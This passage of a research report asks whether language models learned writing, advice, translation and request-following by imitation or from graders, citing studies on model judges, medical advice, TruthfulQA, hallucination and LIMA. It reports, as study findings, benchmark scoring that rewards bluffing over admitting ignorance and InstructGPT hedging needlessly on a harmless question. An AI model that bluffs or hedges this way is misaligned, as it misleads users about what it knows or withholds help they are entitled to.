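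A grader trained on one audience's preferences can therefore be useful, but there is still no good evidence of a general grader. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (June 2026) still treats human preferences as the standard, and tests model judges on 263 pairs from Ying and colleagues' collection.

### Models that write better than they judge

Writing may be easier for language models to do than to check, unlike the tasks that Wei's law starts from. West and colleagues (2023) proposed the name "Generative AI Paradox" for cases in which a model produces expert-like work but has trouble understanding work of the same kind. People usually learn to recognize a good story long before they can write one. West and colleagues argued that models can skip this step because they are trained directly to reproduce experts' work. In their experiments with text and images, models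 could outperform people at producing answers but did worse than people on tests of understanding.

*Beyond Correctness* suggests that the gap still existed in 2025. Models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the texts, and annotators gave the typical preferred text in English the top score, which meant it was original and good enough to publish. Yet models from the same families, acting as judges, could barely distinguish such texts from ones the annotators considered competent but predictable.

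This tests the paradox only indirectly. Each model wrote five responses to every request, so an excellent one could be luck, and Ying and colleagues did not have a second group of people judge the finished pairs. The grader that reached 81.8 per cent in English was a small model, with 7 billion parameters, which suggests that suitable training can teach a model to judge. None of these experiments included the leading models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

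If a model writes better than it judges writing, developers can't count on improving its drafts by having it grade them. Imitating human text can then improve the model's writing more than its own judgement could.

### Fluent but uniform

Critics of machine prose complain that so much of it sounds the same, but rarely complain about its grammar. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Davis's counts support her description for verse. One of ChatGPT's fifty poems copied the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, all but two alternated stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. All five imitations of T. S. Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape".

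Those poems came from a 2022 model, but later measurements also show strong regularities. Pangram's 97 per cent detection rate was for prompted excerpts from three companies' models, written in the styles of 50 authors. A second detector, GPTZero, caught 91 per cent. A program could hardly do this unless the excerpts had much in common. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing human writing in Japanese with that of seven models. Stylometry uses statistics to measure features of style, such as how often a writer uses particular words.

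Such measurements show that machine texts share features that human texts lack, but they don't show how similar machine texts are in plot, imagery or ideas. They also don't show that readers mind the shared features. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that the New York Times published in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones.

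Both observations can be true, because uniformity shows only across many texts. A reader comparing two passages may reasonably prefer the smoother one, and would tire of its style only after reading fifty more like it. Every grader described above scores a single text or compares two, so none would penalize a model for writing the same good story every time.

Reinforcement learning probably causes some of this uniformity, and a preference for likely words, which favours clichés, may cause some of the rest. But the fine-tuning experiment suggests that imitation need not produce uniform prose, since further imitation removed nearly all the features that Pangram could detect. The experiment does not show that the fine-tuned models wrote with much variety, because each contributed only one excerpt to the comparison. A model that wrote nearly the same convincing Atwood passage every time could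 have done just as well.

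## Why did advice become plausible before it became reliable?

Models learned to give plausible advice before reliable advice because the text they imitate shows how people phrase advice, but seldom what happened to those who followed it. Advice is plausible if it suits the question and sounds like a sensible person wrote it, but it can still be false or unhelpful. For example, a model might give someone who has found a lump a kind, well-organized reply that is false. Or it might correctly tell them that most lumps are harmless, and lead them to put off a test they need.

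Imitating human text directly teaches a model to sound plausible, because the tone and layout of advice affect nearly every token it learns to predict. It also teaches the model some of what is true, since writers who know a subject tend to agree with each other. But it teaches the model to give helpful advice only as far as the writers knew what helps. Some text does record outcomes, such as the guidelines doctors write after trials and forum posts about which repair fixed a boiler. Advice columns, however, rarely print a follow-up letter saying how things turned out. If nobody has run a trial of Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet, a model can only imitate people's guesses about whether it works.

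### What raters preferred

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, within weeks of its release, on 195 medical questions that verified doctors had answered on a Reddit forum. Three licensed health professionals compared each doctor's reply with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6 per cent of 585 evaluations.

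| | Doctors | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 52 | 211 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

Length accounts for some of the preference for ChatGPT, which fell to 62 per cent when the doctor's reply was in the longest quarter. The judges were also coauthors of the study, and they did not assess accuracy separately, although they could consider it when rating quality.

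Two of the published examples show how much preferring an answer can differ from checking it. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The judges gave the doctor's reply a higher average score for quality (4.67 out of 5, versus 4.33 for ChatGPT's), yet all three preferred ChatGPT's reply, which they found much more empathetic. Another person had swallowed a toothpick. ChatGPT replied that without symptoms it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through, and the judges gave that answer 4.67 for quality, although nobody in the study found out whether the toothpick had passed.

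The doctors were volunteers writing short replies, and may not have been trying to sound kind. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared GPT-4 with writers who were trying to. GPT-4 answered 50 questions about social dilemmas from ten well-known columns, and 404 people each read one question with both its answer and the columnist's. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. GPT-4's answers were about twice as long, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and answers of equal length, and got the same result. People could not tell which answer came from the computer, but 77 per cent in the first survey and 85 per cent in the second said they would want a human to answer a question of their own.

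Raters' beliefs about who wrote a reply also affect their ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison using members of the public as raters, and they again rated the chatbot's replies higher. But they found a reply more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written it, whoever the real author was. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could not distinguish GPT-4's advice from that of experts in a Swedish newspaper, and they rated advice higher for scientific quality when they thought an expert had written it.

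Judgments of advice also depend on the reader's expertise. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study of questions about sleep in which lay readers found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic and more helpful than those of sleep specialists. Professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. Doctors also did better than ChatGPT in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of real questions about medicines. Evaluators in that study recognized at least 69 of the 70 chatbot replies.

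Newer models still do well in comparisons with Reddit replies. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to health questions in ten areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the standard in more than 90 per cent of ratings in nine areas, and GPT-5 did so in seven. Doctors' replies on Reddit failed it in at least 45 per cent of ratings in nine areas. Recognizing uncertainty was one of the areas where GPT-5 fell short of 90 per cent. Failing to recognize uncertainty doesn't make a reply less pleasant to read, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

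### What happened when people used the advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured decisions instead of ratings. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked.

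When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than people without them. Each model could produce the necessary information, but a person had to describe the case to it and then act on the reply, and much of the accuracy was lost in those steps. Rating a model's answer to a complete question would not measure that loss.

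A good adviser asks questions when a description is incomplete, and models seem to be weaker at asking than at answering. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. Experts scored 4.25 for professionalism in interviewing, which reflects how efficiently they gathered information, while the best model scored 3.72. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees beat the strongest specialized medical model by 27 percentage points on average, and experts beat it by 37.

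The subjective ratings in the same study mostly favoured the models. The best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, against 1.22 for the experts, and also did better on diagnostic rigour and appropriateness of treatment. So even in 2026, assessors could find a model's diagnosis more rigorous while objective measures favoured clinicians. Neither study followed real patients, so we don't know how much good or harm the advice would have done.

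Inconsistency can reveal a bad adviser even when nobody can establish the right answer, because if a model gives opposite advice on the same question, at least one answer must be wrong. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that ChatGPT was unreliable by this standard in 2023, but that its advice persuaded users anyway.

### False answers that come from good imitation

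Successful imitation would produce some bad advice. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, answered only that you smash a mirror. A model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, and the largest, with 175 billion, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

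Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the training text. For example, people who write about broken mirrors often mention the superstition that breaking one brings bad luck. A larger model predicts their writing better, so it is more likely to repeat the superstition. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem instead comes from failing to learn the pattern, so more training should help.

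TruthfulQA tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, and a person with internet access on 94 per cent. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

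Larger models gave more informative answers, which may have put them at a disadvantage because vague answers are less likely to be false. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers were impossible. The researchers had dropped some of the questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which could have made that model look worse. However, they had not selected questions this way for GPT-Neo/J, and its scores also fell with size. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, so the misconceptions in the original questions seem to have caused the decline.

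The finding is about models that had learned mainly by imitation, and it no longer describes chat assistants well. Lin and colleagues expected further training for truthfulness to help more than making models larger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several post-training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, that have since reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

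That improvement fits the verifiability thesis fairly well. Each question in TruthfulQA had a source and a list of true and false answers. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 as a grader, and it agreed with human judgments of whether an answer was true 90 to 96 per cent of the time. Common misconceptions are also the easiest errors of this kind to correct, because somebody has usually written down the correction. If nearly all writers shared an error, neither the model nor its graders would have a correction to draw on.

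### Why models guess

Other false statements arise because a fact rarely appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Imitation training explains why a model would do this. Suppose its training text gives many people's birthdays but not this person's. The model learns that a date follows the words "birthday is", but not which date. It minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so whichever date it produces has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Imitation training also teaches it to say "I don't know" only about as often as people do in the text, and people seldom write about birthdays they don't know.

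Kalai and colleagues make the argument general by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

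Here the error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, |V| is the number of possible valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misclassifies 10 per cent of the statements in a test about birthdays, about 20 per cent or more of the birthday statements it writes will therefore be false.

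If facts follow no pattern, a model will be unable to classify those that never appear in its training text. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of the share that never appear. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it covers errors from guessing but not superstitions copied from the text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under that definition, the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck would be a fact if the documents included it. A model can give unreliable advice both by guessing and by repeating errors in its training text, and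 models trained on real text should make more errors than the proof requires.

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would score −0.8 on average, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

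Most of these benchmarks have answer keys, so they meet Wei's criteria of objective truth and fast checking. Yet a developer who optimizes a model for them will reward bluffing, a serious fault in an adviser. The argument shows that test scoring encourages bluffing, but not how many of today's false statements it causes.

### Walking to the car wash

Karpathy's example of a model that advises walking to a nearby car wash started with a post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user named Kevin put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk.

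*Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy as saying in an April 2026 talk that Claude Opus 4.7 could find unknown security flaws in software and still give this answer. He attributed the contrast to reward signals, which laboratories supply mainly for tasks that a program can check. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) added that the laboratories choose which tasks to include by expected revenue, but that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

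The car-wash question is easy to verify, so the first half of this explanation does not fit it. The question has one right answer, and *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) graded replies automatically by searching for phrases that recommend driving or walking. If a missing reward is the cause, it is missing because nobody thought the question worth training on. Karpathy's second factor, what laboratories choose to include, must therefore explain most of this example.

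A simpler explanation does not involve rewards. People rarely write down what is obvious, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there, but they often write that it makes sense to walk a short distance. A model that imitates them would learn the second idea much better than the first.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports part of this. It compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" when the car wash was 100 metres away. Six preferred walking in all six wordings, and they got only 9 of 108 prompts right across three scenarios with a similar catch. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, whereas changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. As the distance increased, the models shifted from walking to driving much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The car wash made driving somewhat more probable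 at every distance, but usually not enough to change the answer at 100 metres. Larger models were not consistently better.

However, changing only the prompt was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer correctly, so it must already have had the knowledge it needed. With a short prompt that structured its reasoning, it recommended driving in all 100 attempts and stated each time that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

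In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same gap on a larger scale. They gave 12 models 1,145 questions with a hidden obstacle, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the obstacle and refused to plan around it in only 54.8 per cent of cases. Eight models did so in less than 30 per cent. The researchers had favoured questions that a strong model got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

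In 13 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the answer mentioned the obstacle but went along with the request anyway. When the researchers asked about the obstacle in such cases without the surrounding task, the models could often state the relevant fact. The researchers conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But the models had already mentioned the obstacle in these cases, which makes the result less surprising and weaker evidence about the cases where they never mentioned it.

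So models did learn the obvious fact, at least for the car wash, but the results suggest that imitation didn't teach them when to use it. Text about car washes makes it clear that cars go there, but writers rarely mention this when deciding how to travel, because few people would consider going without the car.

Rewards could presumably teach that, as Karpathy's account implies, but rewards for other tasks have not taught it as a by-product. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with rewards on a great deal of mathematics, avoided the trap in only 24 per cent of the questions set by Wu, Xue and colleagues. They suggest that recent methods for training reasoning helped cause the problem by making models better at using the details in a question. In a mathematics exercise, the numbers usually matter. None of these experiments compared one model before and after reinforcement learning, which would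 show whether rewards reduce the fault, worsen it or have no effect.

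## Was there a hidden grader all along?

Graders contributed to these skills mainly by selection. They helped developers choose what a model should imitate and made the model more likely to use abilities it already had. A defender of the verifiability thesis could argue that graders played a larger role because predicting the next word is itself an easily checked task, because people graded the training text before any model processed it, or because imitation produced only raw material, which became useful once people started rating the models' answers.

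### Is predicting the next word a verifiable task?

Next-token prediction meets Wei's criteria even better than a program with unit tests. Everyone can agree on which token the writer used. Comparing it with the model's prediction takes a tiny fraction of a second, and computers can make thousands of comparisons at once. The comparison is exact, and the score is continuous because the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the writer's token.

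This check needs the written text, but a program also needs the correct answer to check a competition mathematics problem, as Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability*. Kim calls such an answer key "privileged information" because developers have it during training but not when the model is given a new problem. Researchers still count competition mathematics as verifiable, so a defender can reasonably treat each page of training text as the answer key to its own tokens.

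There is also a mathematical version of the argument. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider a model that receives a reward R for each answer and a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original probabilities, p₀. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

q(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(R(answer) / β) / Z

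where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let the reward be β × ln(p_demo / p₀), where p_demo is the probability that a human demonstrator gives the answer. The formula then makes q equal to p_demo. If a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.2 and 60 per cent of writers choose it, the reward for "tea" is β ln 3, and the best model raises its probability to 0.6. Imitating people is therefore equivalent to maximizing a certain reward. But nobody can calculate that reward without knowing how often people give each answer, so it adds no information to the demonstrations. Li and Liu themselves warn that training on demonstrations does not actually construct such a reward.

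The next-token check is exact, but it measures agreement with one text. In Kim's account, whether a solution is correct depends only on the problem and the solution. A completed sudoku, for example, is right or wrong no matter who set it. But if one page has "She poured the tea" and another has "She poured the coffee", the prediction "tea" is right only on the first, although the preceding words are the same. The check is a very noisy measure of whether a text is good, which is what Wei's low-noise criterion concerns.

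Two research teams found that a model's answers can improve while its predictions of human text get worse. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,000 examples of helpful answers. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting other people's answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for following requests. Its loss on new demonstrations started to rise after one pass through the training examples, but human ratings kept improving, so they made 16 passes. Zhou and colleagues chose which version to keep by hand, and Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model, rather than the loss, to choose theirs.

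Overconfidence probably explains much of this. If a model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.99 and "tea" 0.01, its loss is 4.6 nats whenever the writer chose "tea", compared with 0.9 if it had given "tea" 0.4. But a reader has no reason to object when the model writes "coffee". Both results come from repeated training on a small set of examples, whereas in pretraining a lower loss usually goes with better writing.

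If next-token prediction counted as verification, the thesis would also be unable to rank tasks by how easy they are to check. Essays and diet advice are hard to check, but the next word in either is as easy to check as the next word in a computer program. The thesis would then predict only that models learn whatever people have written about at length, which is largely true but is a claim about data. The thesis couldn't explain why models are better at mathematics than at business strategy, since people have written plenty about business strategy too.

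### Had people already graded the text?

Published text has usually survived several human judgements. Writers delete bad sentences, editors turn down articles, and readers share the pages they like. Training a model on what survives resembles reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, except that the model is never trained on the failures. OpenAI deliberately did something similar with text-davinci-002, which it trained to imitate outputs that labelers had given the top score. Reddit users unknowingly selected the training text for GPT-2, because OpenAI used only pages from links that had received at least 3 karma.

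Selection of this kind can have a measurable effect. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 filtered ones. The filter required a score of at least 10 from users' votes and removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. ChatGPT rated the second model's responses 0.5 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no further improvement. Because the filter combined votes with rules about style, we can't tell how much the votes contributed. The researchers trusted votes less on Reddit, where jokes often beat serious answers, so they picked their Reddit examples by hand.

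Developers now often filter pretraining text with a classifier, a model that estimates the quality of each page. Human judgement may influence such a filter only indirectly. The classifier in *MiniCPM4* (2025) learned from examples of good text that included answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, real teaching materials and textbook-style passages written by language models. Other classifiers learn from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter.

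*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these filters reliably improve results on standard tests, mainly by excluding bad pages rather than by making the training text more like the high-quality examples. In some cases, a model trained on the filtered text beat one trained directly on those examples. The benefit also depends on how the filter defines quality. In experiments with German text, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that one classifier improved accuracy, while another, which looked for educational pages, did no better than leaving the text unfiltered.

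A filter's decision still contains much less information than the page it lets through. If a filter keeps one page in a hundred, it provides 6.6 bits about each page it keeps. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token page provides 3,000 bits. The filter can help choose better French pages to imitate, but the model has to learn French from the pages.

Writers' own judgement, by contrast, affects every word. A translator who considers "gave up" and then writes "resigned" has compared two candidates and kept the better one. But making such choices is a large part of translating. If they count as grading, every demonstration is also a grade, and the thesis again applies to anything people have written down. This kind of grading is also slow, subjective and inconsistent, so by Wei's criteria it should have been a poor basis for training. A defender can answer that slowness doesn't matter when people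 finished the work years ago. That seems right, but it means that having good examples mattered more than being able to check new results easily.

### Did human ratings make the models usable?

GPT-3 was awkward to use. When the researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. A web page might well continue either way, but neither reply helped the person asking.

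Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this with the method OpenAI had used for summaries, which was imitation followed by reinforcement learning from human comparisons. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked models' answers to a wide range of requests. Labelers preferred the smallest resulting model, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. The additional training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used for pretraining.

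This is the best evidence that ratings turned an impressive imitator into a useful product, but some of the improvement did not depend on ratings of the model's outputs. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. InstructGPT's share of preferences fell to 71 per cent when it was compared with GPT-3 using the best prompt they found. Training on demonstrations alone worked better than the prompt, and ratings improved the results further.

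Ratings also did not improve every skill. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English on a standard test. Mixing pretraining text back into the training narrowed the gap but did not close it. InstructGPT also hedged when it didn't need to. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward caution.

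One comparison is evidence against the idea that easily graded tasks are the best to train on. Ouyang and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks, most of which automatic metrics can score. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these copies in 78 and 79 per cent of comparisons, and the copies did slightly worse than the model that had only imitated the contractors' demonstrations. The researchers explain that about 57 per cent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent for classification or question answering.

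### How little training is enough?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough for post-training. To test this, they trained LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning.

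Crowd-workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA's answer, or found the two about equal, in 65 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which had learned from human ratings, and in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4. These systems had different base models, so the results don't isolate the effect of ratings. In a fairer comparison, LIMA did better than a model that had the same base and had imitated 52,000 examples. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45 to 76 per cent.

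LIMA used no reward model, but it still relied on human judgement. The researchers used votes to find many of the training examples, chose or wrote others themselves, and picked the final version of the model by hand.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left the base model's parameters unchanged. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers in the prompt, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 scored most of the model's answers from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the rest for safety.

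| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Researchers took answers written by a tuned Llama 2 model and checked which token the base model rated most likely at each position. It matched the tuned model's token 77.7 per cent of the time. The largest differences were mostly in stylistic, polite or cautious words, such as "Thank" and "However". This measure probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had begun. It also counts every token equally, even though a single "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal.

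URIAL also had a hidden grader. Lin and colleagues modelled their example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which human ratings had already shaped, and then used those systems to score the results. In a separate check, people agreed with the automatic verdicts in 87.8 per cent of comparisons.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL usually fell short of tuned models on MT-Bench, which tests models on requests and follow-ups. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of 10 on first requests and 5.04 on follow-ups. The tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the problem was that URIAL's examples contained no follow-ups. When the researchers added some, Llama 3.1's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

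But they also found that one base model did fairly well without examples. When it always chose its most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, Mistral scored 6.61 on the first request, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. So some of base models' apparent inability to follow requests comes from how developers sample their output.

A few examples do much less for mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems, and the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5 per cent. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4 per cent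 of the time.

Style seems to need very little post-training, and tests that reward style can make other skills appear to need equally little. But this isn't evidence that mathematics needed a grader, because both copies of the model learned purely by imitation, and the better one had more relevant demonstrations.

### Does post-training teach or draw out?

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the strongest version of the "drawing out" view, claiming that no amount of post-training can produce an ability that a model did not acquire in pretraining. Whether that is true depends on what it means for a base model to have an ability it rarely shows.

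Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given level of performance on a task. They define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that level. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, so their figures are upper limits.

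For translation, the limit is low. Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 22.6 BLEU from English into French with a minimal prompt. A program of 3,992 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the score to 34.4. Those 500 or so bytes are far too few to contain French vocabulary and grammar, so the model must have learned to translate in pretraining.

The results for mathematics and following instructions are more mixed. Getting the best performance from a pretrained Olmo 3 model took programs of about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, so post-training had made existing abilities much easier to reach. But it also raised the best performance, as with SmolLM3, a smaller model, whose best mathematics score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. Post-training had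 included practice material for both tests, which may account for some of the gain.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a model solved only after this training. The base model got 23.5 per cent of single attempts right, but with 64 attempts it solved all 29. Reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more frequent, although longer training also improved reasoning modestly. *KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for a system that searches for information. After training, the system's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few to show what a base model can't do, since some of the 29 mathematics problems took more.

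Allowing unlimited attempts doesn't solve the problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as solving a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. But as Li and Liu point out, a language model gives a tiny probability to many sequences of tokens that it would practically never write, so with enough attempts it could produce almost any short answer by luck. They propose asking what a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search. Under this approach, post-training draws out an ability if it makes outputs the model could already produce within that limit more frequent, and creates one if it makes new outputs possible within the limit.

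By that test, both sides can be right about different tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine simple steps it already knows into longer solutions it could not produce before. In its experiments, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found that rewards helped only when the model sometimes reached a complete solution. A model that knew only the separate steps needed training on examples of how to combine them to produce its first successes, and rewards then became effective.

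### Which skills needed a grader?

Most of this dispute concerns mathematics and search. For the skills in this report, the evidence more clearly supports the view that training draws out existing abilities, and Li and Liu place many cases of style and instruction following in that category. The table gives a rough judgement for each skill. It also includes following requests, because that skill made the others available to ordinary users.

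| Skill | What made it usable | Grader that helped | What the grader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Imitation | BLEU, as a guide for researchers | Selected between systems |
| Fluent prose | Imitation | Filters that removed bad pages | Selected text to imitate |
| Style imitation | Imitation, with more of the author's work | None in the best experiment | – |
| Summarization | Imitation, plus examples or instruction tuning | People comparing summaries | Mostly selected; also taught readers' preferences |
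| Following requests | Demonstrations or a good prompt | People ranking answers | Mostly selected helpful ways to reply |
| Advice | Imitation, but only for plausible advice | People ranking answers; answer keys for facts | Selected truer answers; may have taught caution |

Human comparisons were the most useful of these graders, but they fall well short of what Wei has in mind. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, and its reward model predicted new labelers' choices about 70 per cent of the time. Such a noisy grader could still improve the model because GPT-3 could often produce a good answer already, and the labelers only had to recognize it.

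Giving advice depended most on the grader. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA's questions about twice as often as GPT-3. When a request supplied all the necessary information, InstructGPT made something up in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain return from its altered state. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training requests with false premises, which gave labelers few chances to reward an answer that challenged one.

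## Can a model that only imitates people do better than they do?

A model that only imitates people can do better than all of them, mainly by making fewer mistakes and combining what different people know. There is much less evidence that imitation alone lets it discover something none of them knew. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether systems that learn to predict what people would do are limited to human performance, or might one day write superhumanly persuasive prose.

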